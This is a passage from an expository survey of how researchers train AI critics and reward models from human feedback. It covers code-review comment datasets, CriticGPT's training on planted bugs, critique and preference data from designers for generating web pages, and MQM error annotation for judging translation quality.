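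### From pull request to training pair

Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, built a widely used dataset called CodeReviewer from popular GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Each example starts with a diff hunk, a short stretch of code in which minus signs mark deleted lines and plus signs mark new ones. For the median function, it might look like this:

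```diff
 def median(values):
-    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
+    values.sort()
+    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The dataset pairs each hunk of changed code with the earliest comment from someone other than the author, such as "This reorders the caller's list. Sort a copy." Training works as in the previous section, with the code change as context and the comment as the target. The model learns to predict what a reviewer would write about a change, given that a reviewer wrote something. Since every pair contains a comment, the model gets no practice at withholding comments on good code.

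Li and colleagues trained the same model separately to predict whether a change needs a comment. They treated changes with comments as faulty and changes without them as good, and the model was right 74% of the time. These labels are rough, because a missing comment may only mean that nobody looked closely. For a third task, they found comments on lines that the author later edited, and trained the model to produce the edited code from the original code and the comment. It matched the author's version exactly in 30% of cases.

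The comments themselves are harder to score. The usual measure is BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a generated comment shares with the human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Li and colleagues' model scored 5.32. In one of their examples, a change made a log message less visible, and the human reviewer wanted to leave the message as it was. Their model made the same objection in different words and scored 7.97. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 8.83 with an irrelevant comment that this was "a good example of how to use the docker". Six programmers rated the model's comments on 100 selected changes at 3.6 out of 5 for how informative they were and 3.2 for relevance, which was better than the alternatives. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, reviewed 99 papers and recommended that future benchmarks also run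 the code, for example to check that it builds and passes its tests.

### The 2026 audit

*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, July 2026) examines how many of CodeReviewer's pairs can teach a model to review code. Two researchers with code review experience independently judged 383 pairs drawn at random from the 117,739 in the training set. For each pair, they decided whether the comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write after seeing only the diff. After settling their disagreements, they rejected 184 pairs, or 48%. If the sample is typical, roughly 57,000 pairs in the full training set are unsuitable.

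In the largest group, 98 pairs, the comments didn't ask for any change, and more than half of them were questions. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives an example from the same dataset, in which a reviewer saw a new line setting a flag to true and asked, "Why do we have this flag?" The reviewer may have been politely saying that the flag is unnecessary, and the code's author may have understood that. A model that learns to reproduce the question learns only that reviewers ask such questions.

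In another 25 pairs, the comment was too vague or uncertain to act on. "Not sure about this" beside the median function would belong in this group.

The remaining 61 comments depended on something outside the diff. One comment that Liu and colleagues quote seems to be of this kind. A programmer had wondered in a note whether a configuration file should list certain storage buckets, and the reviewer replied, "The buckets are created via the stackset, customers don't need to provide them." That is a sensible answer from someone who knows the system, but the diff doesn't mention a stackset.

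Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that such pairs teach a model to guess. The training formula shows why. Let $x$ be the diff, $c$ the comment, and $z$ everything relevant that the reviewer knew and the model can't see. The best prediction the model can make is an average over the possibilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, z).$$

Suppose that one in five new median functions duplicates a function the project already has, and that reviewers always point this out. A model that sees only the diff can't tell which ones are duplicates, so training pushes it to give the complaint a 20% probability every time. If the model samples its comments, it will flag a random fifth of new median functions. If it always writes the most likely comment, it may never mention duplication. Training also favors vague comments because they fit almost any context. In the log-message example,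 the model CodeT5 generated the comment "Why do we need this change?"

Earlier audits found a smaller share of bad pairs. Liu and colleagues rejected 98 of 270 training comments (36%), and other researchers had rejected 32% of a sample from the test set. Most of the difference probably comes from the context-dependent comments, which those audits did not treat as a separate problem. Without them, the 2026 figure would also be 32%.

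### Cleaning and rewriting the comments

The simplest remedy is to delete the bad pairs. Liu and colleagues had language models sort the comments into valid ones, which clearly request a change, and noisy ones. In their hand-labelled sample, 85% of the comments GPT-3.5 called valid were actually valid, compared with 64% of comments in the raw data. But the model threw out nearly two-thirds of the valid comments. It kept 39,625 pairs from the whole training set.

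Training on this third of the data raised CodeReviewer's BLEU score from 5.73 to 6.04, while training on a random third gave 5.63. The researchers also rated comments on 100 changes by hand. Average informativeness rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and average relevance rose from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. They did not rate whether the comments were correct, because that often depends on code outside the diff. A model trained only on explicit requests will make more of them, which would raise its ratings even if the requests were mistaken.

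Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried to improve the filter by adding their categories to the instructions, which made almost no difference. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by 2026, so a current model might do better. But even a perfect filter would delete the comments that depend on knowledge of the whole project, and those may be where an experienced reviewer's judgment differs most from a beginner's.

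Other researchers have repaired poor comments instead of only deleting them. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, had a language model remove irrelevant comments and rewrite the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite. The rewritten comments all sounded alike, so in a second version they kept the good originals and used them as examples for rewriting the poor ones. They report that training on either version improved both the comments that models wrote and the code revisions that models made in response to comments. The improvement in the revisions is more convincing, because a language model scored the comments on much the same qualities that the rewriting aimed at. Rewriting also can't supply a fact that the reviewer left out.

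Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review*, tried to restore the missing context. They started with 12.2 million comments that had led to code changes and searched each project's history for the function or class around the change. They then dropped less active projects, changes whose context they couldn't recover, and low-value comments, which left 12,881 comments, or about one in a thousand. A language model expanded each comment to explain where the problem was, what caused it, what harm it might do and how to fix it. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the expanded comments found and described problems about as accurately as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In these examples a human reviewer chose what to object to, but a model supplied most of the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from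 the reviewers' judgment.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Anyone who mines old review comments has to work out what the reviewer meant and whether the reviewer was right. OpenAI avoided both problems by paying people to insert bugs into code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. The model is now two and a half years old, so its scores are out of date. Its training is still worth describing in detail because CriticGPT learned from human comparisons of critiques, whereas Saunders and colleagues had only trained their critic to imitate human critiques.

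Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They could also run an existing critic on the modified code, and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This check made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and gave it an overall rating. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

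McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored well. The human descriptions helped the contractors judge whether a critique had found the real problem, and were also compared with the models' critiques, but the critic wasn't trained to copy them. The descriptions seem to have been important. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on comparisons for unmodified code did far worse, although GPT-4, not people, graded that test.

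The final step was a search. The system forced the critic to quote a passage of code and comment on it, generated several possible comments, kept the best and repeated the process. From 28 candidate critiques, it chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours critiques that make more complaints. These catch more real bugs but also include more false alarms and trivial objections. McAleese and colleagues could therefore adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic, but they didn't know which setting would be best for its users.

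In one example, CriticGPT made both a valid complaint and an unwarranted one. A function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly objected that files in another folder whose name started the same way would pass the test, which is a security hole. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

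### Model, human and combined reviews

When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a person had already caught, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ordinary ChatGPT's just as often. When the bugs were planted, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both models caught many more of the bugs than people did. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to how few comments they made, and partly to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. They think one could surely find people who would have beaten the models, so the result doesn't show that CriticGPT was better than an expert reviewer.

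People still invented far fewer problems than CriticGPT did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added them. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unassisted human ones 60% of the time. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks, though still more than people produced working alone.

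CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to ignore many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. This is a serious limitation for teaching taste this way, because it is easy to plant a wrong index or a missing check and describe it exactly, but much harder to plant a slightly clumsy design that everyone would recognise as a fault.

McAleese and colleagues also studied whether models detect flaws that they fail to explain, a question Saunders and colleagues had raised. They trained detectors to recognise code with planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. So critics could also explain flaws that the detector had missed.

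The test of CriticGPT outside code used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated answers that the first had rated flawless, without seeing a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

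So a critic trained on damaged Python could find faults in other kinds of work. The comparison exaggerates how much the critic helped, though, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% is not limited to them. Some reviewers may also have believed invented problems. Ordinary ChatGPT was not tested on the same answers, and it might have found many of the same faults without training as a critic. The reward model had also learned from general ChatGPT comparisons, so the training was not purely about code.

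In an experiment with harder code, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

### What followed CriticGPT

OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was beginning to build similar critics into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues had assumed that better reviews would lead to better models, because testing this by training one model with the critic's help and another without it was too expensive. Their critic also saw only short pieces of code, not the surrounding project. Later researchers have tackled both limitations. Some reward a critic when revised code passes its tests, and AI reviewers can now read entire projects.

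CodeRabbit is one such reviewer, with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026. It examines how the parts of a project depend on one another, runs more than 25 automatic checking tools, reads past issues and stores what developers have told it. It therefore has much of the context that a model trained on CodeReviewer lacks. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how developers in 239 projects responded to CodeRabbit's comments between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed another 7.3% and rejected 56.3%.

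These figures cover only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, out of 332,693. They leave out developers who fixed a bug or ignored bad advice without replying, so the overall acceptance rate could be higher or lower. The share of accepted comments also rose over the period, and the data end more than a year ago.

The reasons for rejection are more informative than the rate. Developers rejected about 36% of the comments on whether the code worked because they were invalid, for example because the problem didn't exist or someone had already dealt with it. Of the comments on whether the code would be easy to read and change, developers rejected 32% because they conflicted with the project's coding practices or the developer's intentions, and 25% because they were invalid. A reviewer with sound general taste can still be wrong about what a particular team wants.

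Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hold those comments back. The best model had an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for large models without this training. F1 combines the share of rejected comments a model finds with the share of its rejection predictions that are correct. If the score refers only to rejected comments, 76% is only slightly better than predicting rejection every time, which would score about 72%.

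### Learning from the code that survives

Developers also show what they think of code by keeping or deleting it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this as a training signal in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They collected about 38,000 real conversations between people and the coding agent OpenHands, and divided them into about 152,000 pieces, each running from a person's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. For each piece, they measured code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines still present when the developers merged the change.

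They could calculate this for only 4% of the pieces. To learn from the rest, they wrote a rubric of 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped testing or frustrated the user. Language models proposed the features, human experts refined the list, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, labelled every piece. Wang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic, which outputs scores rather than written critiques, to predict both the features and whether the code would survive. The o3 labels serve as something like reasons for the outcomes, which came from the people in the conversations.

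The table compares this critic with simpler ones on two measures. The first is the chance that a critic ranks a successful piece of real work above an unsuccessful one, where guessing scores 0.50. For the second, each critic picked one of eight attempts at each of 148 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, and the score is the percentage of its picks that passed the tests.

| What the critic learned from | Real work | Best of eight attempts |
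|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| No critic (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

A critic trained only on which code passes tests did no better than chance at predicting which code developers would keep. This is evidence against the idea that judgment will emerge from test results alone, although the critic had only 4,238 training examples and also did worse than chance on the benchmark.

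The evidence for the rubric is less consistent. For the best critic, work was successful only if every line survived. When Wang and colleagues required only half the lines to survive, the score on real work fell to 0.54, below that of the critic without the rubric. When success meant that developers merged the change, adding the rubric lowered the score on real work from 0.64 to 0.58 but raised the best-of-eight result from 57.1% to 72.1%. The rubric therefore helped more reliably with choosing among attempts at benchmark tasks than with predicting what developers would keep.

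The rubric also made the critic less dependent on which model had written the code. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it did 8.1 points worse than random. With the rubric, the critic beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. This suggests the rubric's features describe faults that different models share, though both models come from one company and worked within the same agent software.

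Wang and colleagues used the critic to choose examples of good work for training another coding model. Before training, the model solved 46.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 46.2% after training on randomly chosen examples and 47.8% after training on the critic's choices, only six more tasks than before training. Training on the same number of examples in which every line had actually survived raised the score to 50.4%.

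## Design critique as training data

Software can check whether a button works or whether text stands out from its background, but not whether a screen looks cluttered or emphasises the wrong thing. Designers learn to notice such faults partly through critique, commenting on and marking up each other's drafts. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compared four ways of turning designers' feedback into training data for a model that writes web pages. It built on two 2024 projects, UICrit and UIClip, which had shown how hard it is to get a consistent training signal from designers.

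### Written critiques in UICrit

In *UICrit*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had seven designers critique 983 Android app screens. Each critique had to state what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it. The designer also drew a box around the relevant part of the screen. Six of the seven had two years of professional experience or less, so "expert" overstates their experience. The seven designers also read 5,927 comments that Gemini, Google's model, had made about the same screens, and accepted only 13%. The final dataset has 3,059 critiques, including the accepted ones from Gemini.

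Duan and colleagues used this dataset to prompt Gemini, not to train a model. When they asked it to critique a new screen, they included eight critiqued screens in the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new one. Six other design experts scored each comment 1 if it was valid, 0.5 if it was partly valid and 0 otherwise. Gemini's comments averaged 0.31 without the examples and 0.48 with them, a 55% improvement. The human critiques averaged 0.75.

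Even the human critiques contained points that other designers rejected. The six experts also disagreed with each other about which comments were valid. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This test covered only six screens and 17 human comments, and the full dataset can't show how widely designers agree because only one designer criticised each screen. A model trained to reproduce these critiques would learn some objections that most designers share and some that are one person's opinion, with nothing in the data to distinguish them.

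*PerceptUI* (2026) used the same dataset with a model built to imitate human users. Its critiques were more useful than those of the Gemini baselines, but human designers' critiques were still better.

### Planted flaws in UIClip

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained UIClip, a model that scores a screenshot instead of commenting on it. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. UIClip's score is how closely the screenshot matches a description that includes the words "well-designed".

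Most of the training data came from deliberately damaging web pages. A program visited nearly 300,000 pages and took a screenshot of each, then swapped colours, changed font sizes, reduced contrast or disturbed the spacing and took another. This produced 2.3 million screenshots, and each original was assumed to be better than its damaged versions. CriticGPT's training also used planted bugs, but contractors had to insert them.

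Wu, Peng and colleagues also asked 12 designers to compare real app screens and pages written by a language model, which gave them 892 usable pairs. Adding some of these to the training data lowered UIClip's overall accuracy from 75.1% to 73.9%. The drop amounts to five pairs out of 402, so the designers' comparisons had essentially no effect. The researchers think there were too few of them.

UIClip picked the undamaged page 87% of the time, but when designers had compared two real apps, it picked the one they preferred only 58% of the time. Published apps rarely have swapped colours or unreadable text, so choosing between them takes more than recognising damage. Expert feedback should help most with these choices.

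### Four kinds of feedback at Apple

Wu and colleagues suspected that the format caused some of the noise in the data. Suppose a checkout page makes the total price hard to find. One designer might highlight it with colour, and another might move it somewhere less crowded. Both have noticed the same fault, but choosing between two pages that both hide the price won't reveal that fault.

To get pages for designers to judge, the researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model that writes code. It wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions, and UIClip selected the best eight. Then 21 designers at the company, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks. The researchers turned every response into a preference pair:

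- **Ranking.** The designer chose the better of two pages, which gave a pair directly.
- **Commenting.** The designer wrote a list of criticisms of one page. Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the page's code to act on them, and the researchers labelled the new version as better than the old one.
- **Sketching.** The designer drew boxes or points on the screenshot and attached a comment to each. A program found the code for the part of the page under each mark, and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the page with the comments and matching code in front of it.
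- **Revising.** The designer edited the page directly in a design program, and the edited version counted as the better one.

The same model that made the flawed pages also revised them based on the comments. No designer checked the revisions before they were labeled "better". The written comments tended to be general, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", so the model had to infer what to change. The comments on sketches were shorter and more specific, such as "make this text larger".

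The reward model trained on these pairs receives two screenshots and a description of the page, but it also lacks the designer's critique that led from one screenshot to the other. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, the model learned to write the critiques. The Apple experiment tests whether critiques are a good way to produce preference pairs, which is a narrower question than whether a model can learn from experts' reasons.

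### Speed against reliability

To check the pairs, six human-computer interaction specialists on the research team chose the better page in each pair without knowing what kind of feedback the pair came from or which page was labeled "better". They made 695 choices. The table shows how often they agreed with the label and the average time designers took to produce each pair.

| Feedback | Pairs | Time per pair | Agreement | Information per pair | Information in total |
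|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | 0.0002 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Comments | 152 | 1 min 27 s | 57.3% | 0.015 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Sketches | 181 | 1 min 13 s | 63.6% | 0.054 bits | 9.8 bits |
| Revisions | 64 | 3 min 27 s | 76.1% | 0.207 bits | 13.2 bits |

Designers made 4.8 rankings a minute and took 3.45 minutes over each revision, so one revision cost as much time as about 17 rankings. The last two columns are a rough way to judge whether it was worth it. If a label matches another judge's choice with probability $p$, it carries

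$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about that choice. A label that always matches carries one bit, and a coin flip carries none. By this measure an hour of revising yielded more than an hour of anything else, with sketching not far behind, and the rankings were nearly worthless despite their number.

The calculation is fragile, though, because the researchers seem to have made only about 170 choices for each kind of feedback. That is too few to rule out a true agreement rate of 56% for rankings, at which the 1,063 rankings would together carry about 11 bits, more than the sketches. The gap between comments and sketches could also be due to chance.

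The ranked pairs were also harder to judge. UIClip had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two similar ones, while each revision pair shows the same page before and after a professional tried to fix it. One would expect people to agree more often about the revision pairs. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the pages, the researchers could have asked other designers to rank the before and after versions. The researchers themselves preferred the unrevised page about a quarter of the time, so even a designer's own revision often didn't look like an improvement to someone else.

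### From designers' feedback to better pages

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. All of them started from a version of UIClip that had never seen human ratings. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the better and worse pages, training reduces

$$\max\{0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\},$$

which becomes zero once the better page leads by a small margin $m$. With so little data, the researchers adjusted only the model's last layer. They also mixed in pairs that UIClip had labelled, so that the reward model would still recognise the very bad pages that designers never saw.

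The researchers then used the reward model to train the page-writing model, or generator. The generator wrote about 400,000 pages for some 11,600 descriptions, and the reward model scored them all. For each description, the researchers paired the highest-scoring page with another chosen at random, and trained the generator to make the higher-scoring page more likely relative to the other. A reward model that had learned from 181 sketches could therefore label thousands of new pairs, but any mistake it had learned would be repeated across those labels.

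Six members of the research team made 405 blind comparisons between pages from six versions of the generator. Training with plain UIClip, without designer feedback, improved on the original model, mostly by helping it avoid obvious faults such as overlapping text. Sketches and revisions improved it further. Sketches did slightly better than revisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comments and rankings brought no improvement and may have done slight harm.

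The sketches are the best evidence here for critique. Each sketch is a set of written criticisms with locations attached, and sketches worked about as well as having the designer do the repair, in roughly a third of the time per page. The failure of the comments shows that the value of a criticism depends heavily on whether a person or model can act on it.

A second round of comparisons tested whether the sketch-trained reward model could improve generators whose pages the designers had never seen. The reward model significantly improved both Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a much smaller model, and Qwen3-Coder, a newer one. Judges also significantly preferred the improved Qwen3-Coder's pages to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. But even before any design training, Qwen3-Coder had beaten the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, which is about the same size, so switching to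 a newer model helped more than the designers' feedback did. All the trained models also belong to the Qwen family, so they may share faults that other companies' models don't have.

### What the Apple experiment leaves open

The six people who judged the final pages were also the people whose agreement was used to measure the quality of the data. Hiding which model made each page prevented them from favouring a method on purpose, but feedback that matched their taste would still naturally produce pages they liked. Judges from outside the team, preferably working designers, would have made the result much stronger.

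The poor result for comments may also be out of date. Wu and colleagues expect that a stronger editing model would carry out general advice better, and code-writing models are now much better than Qwen2.5-Coder. Because Apple has released the original 152 sets of comments, someone could repeat this part of the experiment with a newer model without collecting new comments.

A larger gap is that no version of the generator learned from a collection of good designs. The researchers left this out because designers rarely write the code that such training needs, and because one description can have many good answers. The revisions are the closest substitute, but they start from a model's flawed page and keep most of its choices. The experiment therefore shows that some kinds of critique beat rankings, but not whether they also beat demonstrations.

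Researchers can collect demonstrations of design work. *FigmaTrace* (Deshpande, Fujinuma and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 200 hours of experts working in the design program Figma and divided the recordings into 3,469 sequences of actions. Four models trained on these sequences got better at operating unfamiliar software, performing comparably to leading commercial models. That test measured only how well the models did the work. A fair comparison of critiques with demonstrations would give one group of designers an hour to criticise pages and another group an hour to make them, then train the same model separately on each group's work.

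Wu and colleagues also did not test how well the reward models judge designs. A reward model can improve a generator by penalising a few common faults, even if its taste is poor in general. Comparing the models' scores with designers' choices on new pages would have shown how much judgment the models had learned.

### How much designers disagree

Such a comparison needs a realistic ceiling, because designers often disagree. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers each compare the same 600 pairs of app screens. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. They agreed more about forms (72%), which have a clear purpose, than about login or media-player screens (54–57%).

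These figures imply a limit on how often a judge with a single fixed taste can match individual designers. Let $q$ be the share of designers who prefer the more popular screen in a pair. Two designers chosen at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Setting this equal to 0.624 gives $q \approx 0.75$, and if $q$ varies from pair to pair, its average is lower. So a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual designer at most about 75% of the time.

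Actual judges did much worse. GPT-5 matched individual designers 57.7% of the time, and a version of UIClip trained on everyone's choices did so 57.5% of the time. Disagreement among designers can't account for all of the gap between these scores and 75%. The models also mispredict preferences that most designers share.

Peng and colleagues then asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on the pairs that had divided the group most evenly. The same few differences kept coming up. Some designers wanted a short, calm list of options, while others wanted more information on the screen. Some found light colours trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked premium. They also disagreed about decorative pictures and about whether a screen should push one main action. Unlike a preference label alone, a written critique can record these differences, which are mostly about priorities.

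Training a separate judge for each designer raised accuracy to 60.2%, although each judge had only a twentieth of the data. The improvement is small, and a single judge trained on the pooled data was better at predicting how strongly designers felt. Peng and colleagues trained only on the designers' choices, and suggest adding their critiques as examples of reasoning in future work.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the question. *TASTE* (2026) measured how closely designers' rankings of the same graphics matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The match was 0.22 for whether the typography followed the written description and 0.10 for colour harmony. Both are low, but agreement was higher on typography, which has more settled rules. *AUV-Bench* (2026) collected ratings and short descriptions of each screen's worst problem from 44 designers, then averaged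 the ratings. An average is more stable than one person's score, but a screen that everyone finds mediocre can get the same average as one that half the designers love and half hate.

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) deals with disagreement by excluding the most disputed criteria from the reward. The researchers began with 16 automatic measurements, such as text contrast and consistent spacing, and 10 broader qualities for AI judges to score. A criterion could count towards the reward only if it matched expert designers' blind choices at least 85% of the time on pairs where it showed a clear difference. Its score also had to fall when the researchers damaged the relevant feature, stay stable, and resist pages built to fool it. Seven measurements and six qualities passed.

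Expert designers preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's 60% of the time. Most of the advantage depended on letting the model inspect a report on its own page and then revise the page. The trained model's pages for different requests also became slightly more alike, plausibly a side effect of rewarding only what experts agree on. The designers gave short reasons for their choices, but the reward doesn't use those reasons directly.

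### Training design critics on known faults

Researchers have recently trained other critics on flaws they planted themselves, so they know the right criticism in advance. *Personalization as Inverse Planning* (2026) trains a critic of presentation slides by altering slides in known ways. The critic compares a slide with examples of the user's preferred style and comments on eight aspects of the slide's design. Most of its reward comes from identifying both what is wrong and what the correct version would be. The reward therefore depends on the content of the criticism, which the Apple reward models were trained without, but the standard comes from the reference slides, not from an expert's explanation.

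*Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) tests whether training on flawed work alone is enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions and answers about graphic designs, with reasoning that refers to specific features of each design. The training improved the model's judgments, and it still helped when they kept only the answers and removed the reasoning. But when they trained only on flawed designs, the model did worse than with either of the other versions. CodeReviewer's comment pairs are similarly skewed toward flawed work.

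## Error annotation in translation and creative writing

Design critiques are hard to compare because each designer decides what to mention and how to word it. Translation researchers give their critics a more structured format. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error in a translation, chooses its category from a fixed list and rates its severity. The errors then add up to a score. The same annotation can train a model to score translations, find their errors, or do both, so translation is a good place to ask whether a judge learns anything from the errors that it can't learn from the score.

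MQM grew out of European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it for WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which holds yearly contests for translation systems and for the automatic evaluators that score them.

### From errors to a score

The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader and costs 5 points. Readers would notice a minor error but still understand the text, so it costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. Translators can also record a "neutral" remark, such as a preference for another style, which costs nothing. They mark at most five errors in a segment (one or more sentences), and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. If $E_a$ is the set of errors that annotator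 $a$ marked and $w(e)$ is the cost of error $e$, the segment's score from $n$ annotators is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{e \in E_a} w(e),$$

where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible.

A report on one of the WMT contests, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, includes a conveniently bad translation. The Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian", and the translation reads "I don't speak Spanish!" A translator might mark it like this:

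| Highlighted text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| I | Accuracy: mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| ! | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

A second translator might decide that "I" misleads the reader about who is speaking and mark the error as major. That translator's total would then be 10.1, and the average of the two annotations would be 8.1.

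The score leaves out most of what the translators noticed. Five awkward phrases count as much as one mistranslation that reverses the meaning. Freitag and colleagues chose this ratio partly for statistical reasons. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it best balanced keeping the rankings stable with telling systems apart. Even the full annotation doesn't record why something is an error, and the translators' personal preferences don't count.

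### Professional translators and crowd ratings

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from the 2020 contest, covering 1,418 English segments translated into German and 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English. For each language pair, they compared ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people. Three professionals from a pool of six marked each segment. The contest's original ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from researchers and translators for English–German.

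In the original ratings, one human translation came last in each language pair, but the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The German translation that had come last rose from tenth to third. It was a deliberate paraphrase with unusual wording, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. For Chinese–English, the original ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the MQM ranking.

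Most of this change seems to come from who did the rating rather than from marking errors. A separate group of professionals, who only scored each segment from 0 to 6, also ranked the human translations first and mostly agreed with the MQM ranking of the systems. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the German paraphrase fifth. On individual segments, the two groups of professionals agreed only moderately (a correlation of about 0.5), so marking errors does change the verdict on particular translations. The study can't show which verdicts were better because it uses MQM as the standard.

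Professionals disagree too. Among the six who marked the Chinese–English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six rated similar amounts of each system's work. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of MQM annotators is about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is better than with simpler rating methods. Because of this noise, Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 rated segments per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

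### Evaluators that score, locate and explain

MetricX learns to predict only a score, from training examples that don't mark which words were wrong. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts from Google's open model Gemma 3 and outputs a single number instead of text. It is trained first on older ratings on a general quality scale, then on a mixture of those ratings and MQM scores. Each example is labeled with the kind of score the model should predict.

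xCOMET also learns where the errors are. It labels each token of the translation as correct or as part of an error of a certain severity, and predicts an overall score as well. GemSpanEval, the second system from Juraska and colleagues, writes out a list of errors with their severities and categories. A word may occur several times in a translation, so the model also copies some of the surrounding text to show which occurrence it means. It finds errors about as well as xCOMET.

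InstructScore, a 2023 system built on Meta's LLaMA, adds a written explanation of each error. MQM annotations contain no explanations, so its developers had GPT-4 produce flawed texts and explain the flaws. The explanations therefore reflect GPT-4's standards rather than those of professional translators.

### Does marking errors make a better judge?

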